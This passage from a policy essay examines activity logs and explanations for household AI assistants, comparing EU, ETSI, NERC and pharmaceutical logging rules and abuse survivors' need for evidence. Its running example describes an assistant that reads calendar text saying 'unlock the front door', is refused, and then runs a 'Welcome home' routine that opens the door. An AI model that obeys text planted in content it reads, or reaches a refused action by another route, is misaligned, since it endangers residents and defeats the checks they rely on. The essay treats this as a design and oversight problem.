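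Such logs would also have to identify a person. To obtain a restraining order in Wisconsin, a survivor must show that the abuse more likely than not took place and must tie the evidence to the abuser. An entry reading "heating set to 30 degrees" does not link the change to anyone, but one that also records the account and phone used might. Stephenson and colleagues therefore ask for detailed activity logs that do not become a new means of surveillance. This request describes the problem fairly but does not specify how to design such logs.

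Both studies are small and drew mostly on white women, so they show how people use these records but not how often. The problem may be growing. NO MORE's *Lessons from the Frontline* reports that referrals to the technology-abuse team at Refuge, a British charity, rose by 78% between the financial years 2024/25 and 2025/26. That figure covers much more than smart homes, and greater awareness could explain part of the rise.

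### Designs that try to serve both sides

Storing the log at home keeps it away from the supplier's staff and from anyone who breaks into the supplier's servers. Home Assistant can already work this way, so the design is practical. But local storage doesn't protect against a partner who controls the computer that holds the log, and it may leave a survivor of abuse worse off than cloud storage would. In Forensic Focus' *Emma Pickering, Head Of Technology-Facilitated Abuse And Economic Empowerment, Refuge*, Pickering points out that the evidence is typically on the perpetrator's device. If the supplier has a copy, the survivor can at least ask the supplier for it.

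Another design, used by Alexa's routines for detecting sounds such as coughing or snoring, records actions but no audio. Amazon neither stores the audio nor sends it to the cloud, so nobody can check later whether the sound was a cough. For the front door, the harness could keep a short label such as "voice, no match to a resident" after it deletes the clip. The label would take up a few bytes and might clear the teenager, but if the recogniser made a mistake, the label would preserve it and nobody could check it against the audio.

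A household could also keep most entries for a few days and lock and alarm entries for much longer. The extra entries would take up little space, but abusers have used doors and alarms to follow their partners' movements. A year of lock entries is the most useful record to have after a burglary, but it is also the best record of when a partner comes and goes.

Separate views would ease this by showing each resident their own requests and hiding everyone else's. Alexa doesn't separate all of its records this way. Amazon warns that notes a person asks Alexa to remember may be accessible to anyone who uses the devices. To separate records, the system has to know who spoke, and some events don't belong to any one resident. Everyone at home has an interest in knowing that the front door opened at 02:14, but perhaps only the person who opened it should see their name in the record, unless there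 is a dispute. The system could also notify all residents when someone views the history or deletes entries, name that person, and stop the account holder from removing the notices. That would have helped the survivor with the doorbell.

Local storage and logs without audio are in daily use, so they are technically feasible. There appears to be no published trial of whether any of the four designs reduces surveillance between partners or helps survivors prove it. The closest study is *Spy-oT* (Turk and Hutchings, 2025), which asked participants to explore connected devices and find ways to misuse them. Participants with very different levels of technical skill all concentrated on non-technical attacks, and Turk and Hutchings concluded that logging and access control both need redesign. Encryption would do little against such attacks, because the abuser is using the product's ordinary features.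 *Spy-oT* discusses the trade-offs of alternative designs but does not test them with survivors and their advocates.

### How long a home needs its logs

The dispute over retention depends partly on how soon residents ask about past actions, which could be measured. Let *F*(*r*) be the share of all questions about past actions that a resident first asks within *r* days of the action. Residents can use a log that lasts *r* days to answer at most that share. The amount of private material in the log grows in proportion to *r*, so moving from 30 days to 18 months exposes about 18 times as much to a thief or a jealous partner, and the benefit is only the rise from *F*(30) to *F*(548).

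No published estimate of *F* seems to exist. Researchers could get one for everyday questions by giving volunteer households a log that goes back a long time and noting how old each entry is when someone looks it up. They would need a separate estimate for rare and serious questions, because a few hundred households might not have a single burglary or court case in a year. Insurers could supply data on the delay between an incident and the first request for a log. Advocates could record how long after the first incident their clients began to look for evidence.

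The log has to last only until someone copies the relevant entries, which may be long before a court sees them. A Wisconsin restraining-order hearing takes place about two weeks after the petition, but a survivor who exports the history on the day of filing doesn't need the original to last until the hearing. If most survivors begin looking within a month, a 30-day log with a safe way to export it might be enough. If they usually begin after half a year, 30 days would be too short, and they would need a way to preserve selected entries earlier, somewhere the account holder could neither read nor delete them.

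## The case for matching the record to the possible harm: rules for consumer products

A third view is that records should be more detailed for actions that could do more harm, rather than equally full or thin for the whole house. If the assistant turns on the wrong lamp, a resident can turn it off again and nobody needs to know why it happened. If it unlocks the front door at 02:14, somebody may want to know the cause weeks later. A supplier could therefore record little about lamps and much more about locks, so that residents give up privacy only where the records are useful to them. European product rules follow roughly this approach.

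### The monitoring duty in the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU regulation from October 2024, sets security requirements for products that contain software or connect to a network. Most of its duties start on 11 December 2027. Annex I, Part I, point (2)(l) requires a product to record and monitor relevant internal activity, including access to data, services or functions and changes to them. The product must also let the user opt out. The manufacturer applies these requirements based on its own assessment of the product's risks. The Act doesn't specify which events to log, how long to keep the logs or who may read them.

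ETSI, a European standards organisation, has drafted those details for household assistants. Its *Cybersecurity requirements for smart home general purpose virtual assistants* (2026) applies to internet-connected products that let people control home devices or use other services through requests in natural language. Manufacturers may comply with the Act in another way, but they have a good reason to follow the standard. Once the EU's Official Journal cites it, authorities will presume that a product which follows it meets the requirements it covers.

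The current text is version 1.0.0 of July 2026, a draft for public comment and a vote. No later version appears to exist. Germany's standards institute, DIN, began work on adopting the text on 19 August, and its project page of the same title (2026) names version 1.0.0. In April, ETSI was planning to publish the final standard in the second half of 2026. The rules could still change, as they did between April and July. The April draft had a separate clause on backing up log files but none on switching logging off. The July draft has a clause on switching logging off, and its general rules on backups now cover logs.

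### What the assistant has to log

ETSI assigns each product to a low, medium or high level according to its most harmful function. A function is potentially harmful if it could affect people's safety or privacy, disturb other devices or networks, or pass on or change sensitive data. Clause 5.14 lists the events to log at each level. In the table, core software means the operating system and similar programs that other software depends on.

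| Event | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts to log in or otherwise prove identity | None | Failed | All |
| Attempts to gain extra privileges | None | Failed | All |
| Attempts to access data or a function | None | Failed | All |
| Settings changes, starts, shutdowns and errors in core software | All | All | All |
| The same events in apps that run high-level functions | None | None | All |
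| Capture and storage of audio or video | All | All | All |
| Transmission of audio or video | None | All | All |

The medium level is suited to detecting attempted break-ins, because a burglar who guesses at a PIN leaves a series of failed attempts in the log. But a resident, a routine, a television or a calendar entry could each have opened the door at 02:14 without anything failing, and a medium-level log wouldn't need to include that. At the high level, the assistant has to log every attempt to use a function, so the unlocking would appear.

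The high level also requires the actual time for each stored entry. Below that, the compliance test only checks that the log preserves the order of events and the intervals between them. A medium-level log could show a failed login four minutes after a restart without showing that it happened in the middle of the night.

### Whether unlocking a door counts as high

The annexes classify functions by type and have no entry for doors. A command to a physical device takes the same level as the function it controls, so the assistant's unlock command is high if the lock's own unlocking function is high. Locks have a separate draft standard, which also covers cameras, baby monitors and alarms, according to DIN's *Cybersecurity requirements for smart home products with security functionalities* (2026).

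A high rating seems likely. ETSI's guidance on tampering puts significant or irreversible effects, such as personal or financial harm, at the high level, and an open door at night could lead to either. The draft also uses unlocking a front door over the internet as an example of multi-factor authentication, where a person proves their identity in two different ways. But the guidance gives criteria only for disclosure, loss, delay and tampering, and not for harm from ordinary use of a function, as happened at 02:14.

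An assistant that lets its account holder withdraw another resident's permissions would be rated high even if it doesn't control a lock, because ETSI's draft gives a high rating to the data that determines who may do what and to any function that can change this data. Almost no products would be rated low, because every product the draft covers communicates over the internet, and functions that establish a network connection are rated medium. The draft doesn't state either result, but both follow from its tables.

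The levels also apply to the whole product, so if one function is rated high, the assistant has to log every attempt to access any function, including each lamp. An assistant that can control locks would have to do this even in a house without a smart lock. This undermines the main attraction of the middle view, which was to keep little information about harmless actions. Setting the level separately for each function would help, but someone would then have to decide in advance which actions are harmless. Turning off the heating is trivial in May but can be dangerous for a frail person in January. A "Welcome home" routine sounds harmless but may unlock the door.

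### How long the entries have to last

At the medium level, the assistant must keep each entry for at least 7 days, until it has written 100 further entries for the same component, or until it has notified the user that the entry will be deleted. The high level raises the first two thresholds to 28 days and 1,000 further entries, and notifying the user remains an alternative. The low level has no minimum. A component is a self-contained part of the product, such as the speaker, the phone app or the cloud service.

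Because the word "or" joins these conditions, a manufacturer only has to meet the easiest one. If a component writes λ entries an hour and gives the user no notice, it has to keep each entry for *T* = min(*D*, *N*/λ) hours, where *D* is the minimum number of days converted to hours and *N* is the number of further entries.

| Entries per hour | Medium level | High level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 days | 28 days |
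| 5 | 20 hours | 8.3 days |
| 20 | 5 hours | 2.1 days |
| 50 | 2 hours | 20 hours |

At 50 entries an hour, a high-level component could overwrite the 02:14 entry at 22:14 the same day. A medium-level component could overwrite a 02:14 entry at 04:14, before anyone in the house was awake.

The high level requires more entries, which fills the 1,000-entry quota sooner and partly defeats its purpose. One spoken request could produce five entries, for capturing, sending and storing the audio, checking the speaker's identity, and using the function. A hundred requests a day would then make 500 entries, each guaranteed to last two days. To keep entries for 28 days, a component could write no more than about 36 a day. Somebody could also flush the log on purpose in less than 17 minutes by generating one new entry per second.

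A notice gives even less protection. ETSI doesn't specify which resident should receive the notice or set a minimum time between the notice and the deletion. The compliance test doesn't check the number of days either. The tester creates an entry, adds more until the log reaches the limit in the manufacturer's documentation, and checks that the original entry is still there or that a notice has appeared.

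The alternatives presumably exist because a cheap speaker has little memory. But the draft already lets one component store its entries on another, such as the cloud service, and encourages manufacturers to exceed the minimum. Requiring both 28 days and 1,000 entries would take little storage. At 50 entries an hour, 28 days produces 33,600 entries, or about 18 megabytes at the 530 bytes that Wang and colleagues needed for an event with its causes. Privacy is a reason to debate the number of days, but the present wording can leave the busiest homes with the shortest logs for reasons unrelated to privacy.

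ETSI treats the log as data whose loss could have serious effects, so a product for private use must let users export it and must support automatic copying to another location. A resident collecting evidence could use the export to keep entries beyond the retention period, provided they can access the log.

### The off switch and access for other residents

Logging is on by default, but the assistant has to give users a clear and easy way to turn it off. This implements the Act's opt-out and gives the household the choice that supporters of thin records want. One resident may also be able to choose for everybody, and ETSI doesn't require the assistant to tell the others that logging has stopped. The log might record the switch-off as its last entry, because the assistant has to log settings changes that affect its core software, but it isn't clear that turning off logging counts as one.

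Users can also remove log entries by permanently deleting data about themselves, which by the draft's definition typically includes log events. A factory reset erases all user data on a device, and in a private home the device may accept a reset from anyone physically present without checking who they are. The draft also doesn't require special protection against tampering for a log stored on a device in a private home. It assumes that the user or trusted people control who can reach the device. That assumption fails in the cases Stephenson and colleagues collected, where the danger came from a partner.

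The rule on access does help residents who don't run the account. Any user must be able to see entries that affect their own privacy and concern a failed login or the capture, transmission or storage of audio or video. A lodger who talks to the kitchen speaker could therefore find out, without asking the account holder, when it recorded her. The draft's definition of a user excludes a visitor who never uses the assistant, even if the speaker recorded them. The clause doesn't cover successful unlockings, so it gives the lodger no right to see that the door opened at 02:14.

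ETSI's example of how to comply goes further than the rule. It describes an overview, accessible to all users, of every voice command the assistant processed. According to a note, such logs may include recorded audio and the commands carried out. If a manufacturer copied this example, someone who asked the speaker for a shelter's number would have to assume that their partner could read the request. Giving each resident a separate view would avoid this, if the assistant can tell who spoke.

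### What a minimum log would show at 02:14

The table below shows what ETSI requires an assistant to log about the unlocking if it sends speech to the cloud and saves the recordings.

| Cause | Medium level | High level |
|---|---|---|
| Resident's command | Audio captured, sent and stored | The same, then use of the unlock function |
| Routine | Nothing | Use of the unlock function |
| Television | Audio captured, sent and stored | The same, then use of the unlock function |
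| Calendar text | Nothing, or audio of an unrelated question | Use of the calendar, then of the unlock function |

The high-level log would help a resident distinguish a routine from a spoken command, and in the calendar case it could provide a useful clue. The assistant has to log access to personal calendars, so an entry for the calendar might appear a few seconds before the entry for the lock. Whether it does depends on how the manufacturer interprets the rule, which covers attempts by "an identity". The log will show that the assistant opened the calendar if that term includes the assistant's own software, but it may not if the term only means people.

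Even then, residents would see the sequence of events but have to guess the cause. Clause 5.14 doesn't require the log to include the reason for an action, the text given to the model, or a link from one entry to the entry that led to it. The draft increases the number of logged events as the possible harm rises, but a resident who doesn't know why a door is open needs more detail about that one event. The source of the request, the confirmation and the link to the previous step would be more useful than many entries about lamps.

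The omission makes sense given the threats that ETSI considered. They include attackers who misuse functions, intercept data or overload a device, and users who make mistakes because they lack information, but not a model that misunderstands a request. The draft requires the assistant to check data from outside and remove dangerous parts, but its example is removing database commands. A filter for database commands would let through an invitation containing "unlock the front door", because the phrase is ordinary English.

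### Other rules for connected products

The older baselines for connected consumer products require less. ETSI's *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (2024), better known as EN 303 645, covers network-connected consumer devices and the services they work with. It recommends that companies check any telemetry they collect, such as usage data, for signs of security problems, and it requires them to tell consumers what they collect and why. It doesn't require a log that the owner can read. ETSI expects later revisions to turn current recommendations into requirements.

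The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Profile of the IoT Core Baseline for Consumer IoT Products* (NIST IR 8425, 2022) similarly recommends that a product securely record information about the state of its parts that could help detect a security incident. It doesn't specify which events to record or how long to keep the records, so a product could satisfy it without keeping any record of why a door was unlocked.

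### A short record that locks itself

Many cars take a different approach, using an event data recorder to save a few seconds of data around a crash. US federal rules, in 49 CFR Part 563, don't require carmakers to fit one, but they specify what a recorder in a light vehicle must capture. The recorder keeps replacing old readings with new ones until the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds or an airbag deploys. It then saves readings such as speed, accelerator position, whether the driver was braking and whether the driver's belt was fastened. If an airbag deployed, the recorder must lock the record so that later events cannot overwrite it.

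For years the rules required data from the five seconds before a crash, recorded twice a second. In December 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration extended this to 20 seconds, recorded ten times a second, with a transition period for manufacturers. The change raises the number of speed readings from about 10 to about 200.

A household assistant could work in much the same way. It could hold the last minute of its inputs, including the text given to the model, in temporary memory and save them only when a door unlocks or an alarm switches off. It would protect the saved record so that later lamp commands could not overwrite it. At 02:14 this would preserve the calendar text without storing a month of conversations. At the 40 kilobytes per request assumed earlier for the model's text, ten door unlockings a day would add 400 kilobytes daily.

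The comparison has limits. A sensor can detect the jolt of a crash, but an unwanted unlocking looks exactly like a wanted one, so the assistant would have to save a record of every unlocking. Those records would also show when people came and went. A one-minute record would miss the mistake if a model had written a routine wrongly several days before. Similarly, a car's recorder can show that the driver didn't brake, but not what the driver was thinking.

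### The AI Act and why it leaves most homes out

The EU's AI Act also requires logging, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. The article specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. These logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

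Article 19 requires providers, the companies that supply the system, to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and for a period that suits the system's purpose. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, who use a system under their own authority. Other laws, especially data protection laws, can change the period. Six months is more than six times the 28 days in ETSI's draft, and it stays the same however many new entries are logged.

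Most household assistants fall outside these duties because they aren't high-risk under Article 6. That article covers uses listed in Annex III, in areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. It also covers AI that is one of certain regulated products, or a safety component of one, if the product needs assessment by an independent body. Annex III doesn't list heating a flat or unlocking its door, but it could cover an assistant designed to infer residents' emotions from their voices. An assistant that acted as a safety component of a gas boiler might qualify under the rules on regulated products. Even then, the duty to keep logs for six months would fall on the provider and not the family, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use.

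The high-risk duties haven't started yet. The EU originally set them to begin on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2027 for regulated products. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The Cyber Resilience Act's monitoring duty begins on 11 December 2027, and for most household assistants it will be the only one of these logging duties that applies.

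## What industrial control systems record, and what would carry over to a home

Power stations, water works and factories also run on software that acts on physical things. Their logging rules cover who has to read the log and what happens when logging stops, which households usually leave undecided. The computers that run such a plant are called an industrial control system. Engineers use the wider term operational technology for any programmable system that monitors or changes the physical world. NIST, the US standards institute, includes building automation and physical access control in its examples, so the term already covers an office door that opens with a badge. A smart lock at home does much the same job, but the industrial rules are written for organisations with staff.

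### Security logs in plants and power grids

IEC 62443-3-3, an international standard from 2013, lists the security functions that an industrial control system must be able to perform. iTeh Standards' *IEC 62443-3-3:2013* includes auditable events, storage capacity, timestamps, response to logging failures and non-repudiation among its topics. The auditable events include logins and other access, faulty requests, backups, and changes to settings or to the log itself. Each record needs a time, source, category, type, event number and result. SEW-Eurodrive's *Fulfillment of the requirements (FR2)*, a manual from a German maker of electric drives, gives the same six fields for IEC 62443-4-2, the sister standard on components.

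The system must have enough storage for its log. If logging fails, it has to alert staff and keep essential functions running, so that a full disk doesn't stop a turbine. Non-repudiation means the plant can establish whether a particular person took an action, even if that person denies it. Authorised staff and their software tools can read the log but not change it. The standard doesn't set a number of days, a clock accuracy or a schedule for reading the log, so each plant has to decide these. The component clauses on events, storage, logging failures, timestamps and non-repudiation may soon change, because ELOT's *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026), a draft European amendment, modifies them.

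NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, SP 800-82 (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), takes a similar approach. The current third revision, from September 2023, adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls to systems whose failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. The catalogue leaves blanks for each organisation to fill in with how precise its timestamps are, how long it keeps its logs and how often somebody reviews them.

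The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes binding standards for the power grid. Requirement R4 of its *CIP-007-6* applies to computer systems that could have a medium or high impact on the grid. Utilities must log successful logins, failed logins, failed access attempts and malicious code, as far as the equipment can detect them. They must also set up alerts for malicious code and logging failures. For high-impact systems, and for medium-impact systems at control centres, they must keep the logs for at least 90 days where technically feasible. For high-impact systems only, they must review a summary or sample of the logs at least every 15 days to find intrusions that nobody noticed at the time.

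An entry on a high-impact system therefore stays available through about six reviews. Under NERC's grading, a utility that misses one deadline but reviews the log within 22 days commits a lower-level violation, while one that misses two or more intervals commits a high-level one. R4 doesn't specify how accurate clocks must be. The standard's three-year retention period applies to evidence of compliance, not to the event logs.

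CIP-007-6 is still in force, but in March 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved its successor, CIP-007-7.1, which takes effect in 2028. The order took effect on 26 May 2026, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026), and utilities may adopt the successor early starting six months after that date. The new standards let a utility skip a requirement that its equipment cannot meet and choose its own substitute. FERC objected in *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) that utilities could do this without telling anyone, and ordered NERC to write criteria for the exception and require utilities to report using it.

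Even grid rules don't require utilities to keep everything. NERC's CIP-015-1 covers monitoring of traffic inside a utility's networks. Texas RE, the Texas grid's compliance body, says in its presentation *Internal Network Security Monitoring* that a utility must keep data on traffic it finds anomalous at least until it has finished dealing with the anomaly. NERC adds in its drafting text that utilities need not keep detailed traffic data unrelated to an anomaly.

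### Which alarm came first

Plants keep a second kind of log to find the causes of faults. A sequence-of-events recorder timestamps each change of a switch, valve or alarm contact to the millisecond, because one fault can set off dozens of alarms within a second.

Suppose a pump at a power station stops, and the operator's screen shows two alarms at 14:03:07, "oil pressure low" and "pump stopped". The oil may have leaked, and the protection system stopped the pump to save its bearings. Or an electrical fault may have stopped the pump, and the oil pressure fell because the pump's shaft drives the oil supply. The plant needs a mechanic for the leak but an electrician for the fault. If the recorder shows low oil pressure at 14:03:07.412 and the stop at 14:03:07.437, the pressure fell 25 milliseconds before the pump stopped, so the stop can't have caused the drop in pressure.

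This works only if the clocks agree. Let *t*ₐ and *t*ᵦ be the recorded times of two events, and *e*ₐ and *e*ᵦ the largest errors of the clocks that stamped them. Event A certainly came first only if

*t*ᵦ − *t*ₐ > *e*ₐ + *e*ᵦ.

With clocks accurate to 2 milliseconds, the right-hand side is 4 milliseconds and the order of the two pump alarms is certain. It rises to 100 milliseconds if the clocks are accurate only to 50 milliseconds, and the same two entries no longer show which alarm came first. After the blackout of August 2003 in the north-eastern United States and Ontario, investigators struggled to put events in order because many recorders' clocks had not been synchronised. NERC's standard for recording grid disturbances, PRC-002, now requires clocks to stay within 2 milliseconds of universal time.

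The order of events can rule out a cause but can't prove one. If the oil pressure fell before the pump stopped, some third fault might have caused both. Engineers can check this against their knowledge of the plant, since they know at what pressure the protection system trips and how long it takes. Nobody has comparable knowledge of a language model. A log may show that the assistant read the calendar two seconds before it tried to unlock the door, but not that the first event led to the second.

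### A reader before the medicine leaves the factory

Medicine makers must keep a log and have someone review it. In the United States, 21 CFR Part 11 sets the rules for electronic records that companies keep under Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requirements. It requires secure, computer-generated audit trails that record the date and time whenever an operator creates, changes or deletes a record. A change must leave the earlier information readable, and the company must keep the trail for at least as long as the record itself.

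For example, a laboratory tests a batch of tablets that must contain at least 95% of the labelled dose. The first result is 93.8%. The analyst adjusts how the software reads the measurement and gets 95.6%. The final report shows only a pass, while the audit trail shows both results, the adjustment and the analyst's name. The adjustment may have been legitimate, but someone other than the analyst has to decide whether it was.

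The manufacturing rules in 21 CFR Part 211 require a second person to review the laboratory's original records for accuracy and completeness and to sign that they have done so, which makes one identifiable person answerable for the review. Part 11 doesn't specify a reviewer. FDA guidance from 2018 recommends that whoever reviews a record also review the audit trail of changes to its critical data before approving it.

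The EU's counterpart is Annex 11 to its guide on good manufacturing practice (GMP). The 2011 version asks companies to consider, based on a risk assessment, whether to include an audit trail, and to document the reason for each change or deletion of relevant data. They must also review the trail regularly and be able to convert it into a generally understandable form. The European Commission released a longer revision for comment in July 2025.

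A typed reason is still only the analyst's own account, but the second person can compare it with the two results and ask the analyst about it, which someone who reads only the log could not do.

### When AI enters the control room

The standards for grids and plants date from before language models could operate equipment. A newer document, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, covers machine learning, language models and AI agents. CISA, the US agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure security, published it in December 2025 with eight partner agencies from the United States and six other countries. It is voluntary guidance for owners and operators of critical infrastructure.

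CISA recommends that operators log the inputs and outputs of every AI component so that they can trace the AI's decisions for compliance and for investigations after an incident. It also recommends giving the AI its own identity in the log, distinct from those of ordinary machines and users. A separate identity would have helped the couple in the Home Assistant forum, whose log put the husband's name on commands his wife gave by voice. An entry reading "assistant, on a voice request through the husband's account" would not have implied that he gave the command himself.

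In one of the guidance's examples, a model reads plant data and predicts when equipment will need maintenance. Its audit trail holds all the model's operating data, including timestamps, inputs and outputs. This goes beyond IEC 62443-3-3. In a home, that standard's "source" field could name the assistant as the origin of an unlock command without preserving the calendar text the model had read.

CISA is much less confident about explanations. It suggests that operators ask for AI outputs with clear documentation of how the system reached them and explore tools for making models more understandable. But it says it is an open question whether such tools would be adequate for operational technology. It also warns that companies may struggle to produce a robust audit trail of AI decisions, even where regulators require one.

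The guidance states, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety." Functional safety here means preventing physical harm to people and property. CISA advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop, and to keep conventional automation or manual control available as a fallback. It also says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". A household assistant that decides at 02:14 whether to open the front door is arguably making a safety decision with no operator on duty.

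### The rules side by side

The table compares three sets of industrial rules with the high level of ETSI's July 2026 draft, the strictest level for household assistants.

| | IEC 62443-3-3 | NERC CIP-007-6, R4 | Medicine manufacture | ETSI draft, high level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events | Access, errors, backups, changes to settings and to the log | Logins, failed access, malicious code | Creation, change or deletion of a record | Attempts to use data or functions, software events, audio and video |
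| Clock accuracy | Timestamps, no figure | No rule | Date and time, no figure | Actual time |
| Retention | Enough storage, no number of days | 90 days | As long as the record itself (US) | 28 days, 1,000 further entries or a notice |
| Protection | Against unauthorised access, change and deletion | No rule in R4 | Earlier values stay readable (US) | No special protection on a device at home |
| When logging fails | Alert staff, keep essential functions running | Alert | Report and assess as an incident (EU) | Log errors in core software |
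| Who must review, and how often | No schedule | The utility, every 15 days, for high-impact systems | A second person before approval (US), regularly (EU) | Nobody |
| May the owner switch it off? | Covers the ability to log, not its use | No | No, where the rules require a trail | Yes |

Neither these industrial documents nor, apparently, any other published work proposes applying the industrial rules wholesale to homes. The reasons are practical, since a plant has paid operators, a fixed process and often a legal duty to review, while a home log would describe the same people who read it.

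### What would carry over

**Events.** NERC's requirement to log successful logins is worth copying for locks and alarms, because someone with a stolen password may cause no failed attempts. ETSI requires entries for successful uses only at its high level. The log should also include the inputs and outputs in CISA's guidance, because a plant's operators can compare a command with the process they know, but a resident can't tell from an unlock command what the assistant thought it had been asked to do.

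The weakness that the energy commission found in NERC's exception would also carry over to a home. A cheap lock may be unable to log some events, and a rule can reasonably excuse it as long as the buyer knows which ones. The manufacturer could list them on the packaging or in the app.

A home rarely needs clocks accurate to the millisecond. The steps in the earlier log entry for the calendar case are two seconds apart, so clocks accurate to within one second are just about good enough to establish their order.

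Cheap clocks can drift further than that. A quartz clock off by 20 parts per million gains or loses 1.7 seconds a day, or about 52 seconds in a month. If the lock keeps its own log and its clock has run slow for a month, it will record the 02:14:09 unlocking as 02:13:17, before the assistant read the calendar. A resident comparing the two logs might conclude that the assistant was not involved. The lock should therefore set its clock from the network every day, and the hub should record when each report arrives. Linking each entry to the one that caused it would help more than recording times to more decimal places.

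NERC's 90-day log retention period gives a utility time to discover an intruder who has gone undetected for weeks. A home has enough storage to keep logs that long, but they would record three months of the household's comings and goings, and no security team would be checking them for intruders.

The rule in CIP-015-1 fits a home better. The assistant could delete detailed entries early by default. If a resident marked an event as unexplained, it would keep the entries around that event until someone resolved it. The drawback is that someone has to notice the event before the assistant deletes the entries, which is somebody's job in a plant.

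**Protection.** Read-only access for most users would carry over easily. The medicine rule that earlier values must stay readable would not, since a resident may have a good reason to delete a request for a shelter's number. A home log could instead keep a marker showing that somebody deleted an entry, and when, without its contents. However, a controlling partner who saw the marker could demand to know what it replaced. It would be safer to require markers for deleted lock, alarm and camera entries and let residents delete their own spoken questions without a trace.

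Of the industrial rules, the one requiring an alert when logging fails has the strongest case for copying in a home. The alert reveals almost nothing about anybody's private life, and every resident can understand it. ETSI's requirement to log software errors is a poor substitute, because a program that has stopped writing entries can't record its own failure. The alert should come from another part of the system, such as the phone app when it stops receiving entries.

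The other half of the IEC rule, that essential functions keep running, also suits a home. Residents must be able to leave the house even when the log's disk is full. But the assistant's decisions aren't essential in this sense, so when the log is down, the harness could stop the model from unlocking doors while the key, keypad and inside handle keep working.

**Review.** The 15-day review wouldn't carry over. At the 600 entries a day estimated earlier, a household would have 9,000 entries to read each time, which would take five hours at two seconds per entry. Sampling, which NERC allows, would cut the work but could easily miss the one unlocking that mattered. ETSI's retention rule wouldn't support such a review either, because a busy component may already have overwritten the oldest entries.

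The medicine rule is a better model because it ties the review to an event rather than the calendar. The system could ask in the morning, "The front door opened at 02:14 without a confirmation. Did you expect this?" It would have to ask rarely. NERC warns utilities against swamping their staff with insignificant alerts, but it suggests alerts for login attempts on certain accounts outside business hours, which are similar to a door being unlocked at night. Deciding whom to ask is harder in a home, where no resident is as independent as the second reviewer.

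A utility that doesn't log the required events commits a severe violation on NERC's scale. Applying the same rule to a family would force people to record their own movements, so ETSI is right to allow an off switch for logging. The industrial rules still support telling everyone in the household when someone uses it, because turning off a log leaves the same gap as a failure.

CISA's guidance advises plants to negotiate terms with their suppliers that let the operator disable particular AI features. A household that doesn't want a record of its front door could use a similar control to stop the assistant from operating the lock, while still using the assistant for the lamps.

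## The case for explanations on request

Unlike a power company, a household doesn't pay anyone to read its logs. At the 600 entries a day estimated earlier, few residents would search for the one that explains why the front door unlocked at 02:14. They would rather ask the assistant, and a one-sentence answer can tell them whether to talk to their teenager or switch off an automated routine. A good answer also reveals less than a log, because it covers only the door and not when everyone else came and went.

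Residents may also want to know why something didn't happen. *Cases for Explainable Software Systems* (Sadeghi, Klös and Vogelsang, 2021) collects confusing situations in smart homes, including several in which a device doesn't carry out a command. In one, Bob turns on the dishwasher at 7 pm, but it doesn't start because he once set a rule to save electricity at peak times. A record of the dishwasher's actions that evening would be empty. Sadeghi and colleagues expect people to need explanations more when an action is costly or complex, and less as they get used to it. Residents are therefore more likely to need an explanation when a door opens at night for the first time than when a lamp comes on as it does every evening.

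On this view, suppliers should focus on giving good explanations when users ask for them, and keep only the log entries needed to do so. The number of entries needed depends on how the assistant produces its explanations.

### Amazon's "why" command

Amazon announced the command "Alexa, why did you do that?" on 25 September 2019, along with "Alexa, tell me what you heard", which reads back the latest voice request. The "why" command would explain Alexa's response to that request, according to Digital Trends' *Amazon makes Alexa more transparent with ‘Tell me what you heard’ feature*, and was due later that year (TechRadar, 2019).

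The command now covers more events, including recent voice requests, Bluetooth connections and routine triggers, according to Amazon's *Ask Alexa to Tell You Why Something Just Happened*. It also accepts other wordings, such as "What just happened?" Amazon promises only a "short explanation". In an example from Pocket-lint, music starts unexpectedly and Alexa explains that someone in another room is connected via Bluetooth, which is enough for a resident to go and look.

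The command works less well for the front door. If a resident wakes at 07:00, asks for the weather, and then notices the open door, the command may produce an explanation of the weather report, because "that" refers to something recent. The resident would need a way to ask about a particular device and time.

Amazon's help page doesn't say whether the command works the same way in Alexa+, the version built on language models. Amazon's *Conversations with Alexa+* tells customers they no longer have to memorise commands, so they can presumably ask in their own words, but it is unclear whether the answer still comes from a record of what happened.

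### Four ways to answer the question

An assistant could produce an explanation in at least four ways. The table applies them to the calendar case, in which the model read an invitation, failed to unlock the door directly and then started the "Welcome home" routine.

| Method | What it needs from the log | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Read back the rule that fired | The rule, its trigger and its wording at the time | "The 'Welcome home' routine unlocked the door." |
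| Search the log for the chain of causes | Each step, with links or exact times | "The assistant read your calendar, tried to unlock the door, was refused and ran 'Welcome home'." |
| Have a language model summarise the log | The same steps, in a form the model can read | "While checking your appointments, the assistant ran a routine that opened the door." |
| Ask the model that acted | Possibly nothing | "You asked me to let you in." |

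Reading back the rule works well for fixed routines if the program has the version that ran at 02:14, because it then repeats the text that controlled the action. It doesn't work when the model chose the action itself, as when a Consumer Reports reviewer remarked that the bathroom was damp and Alexa+ turned on the exhaust fan. In the calendar case there is a rule to read back, but it doesn't show what started the routine, which is what the resident needs to know.

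A search can go back further, from the lock to the routine that triggered it, and then to the calendar entry that triggered the routine. If the log links each entry to its cause, the search follows those links. Otherwise it has to infer causes from timestamps, and may pick an event that only happened at around the same time. If an entry is missing, the search stops early, and the resident may mistake the last step found for the original cause.

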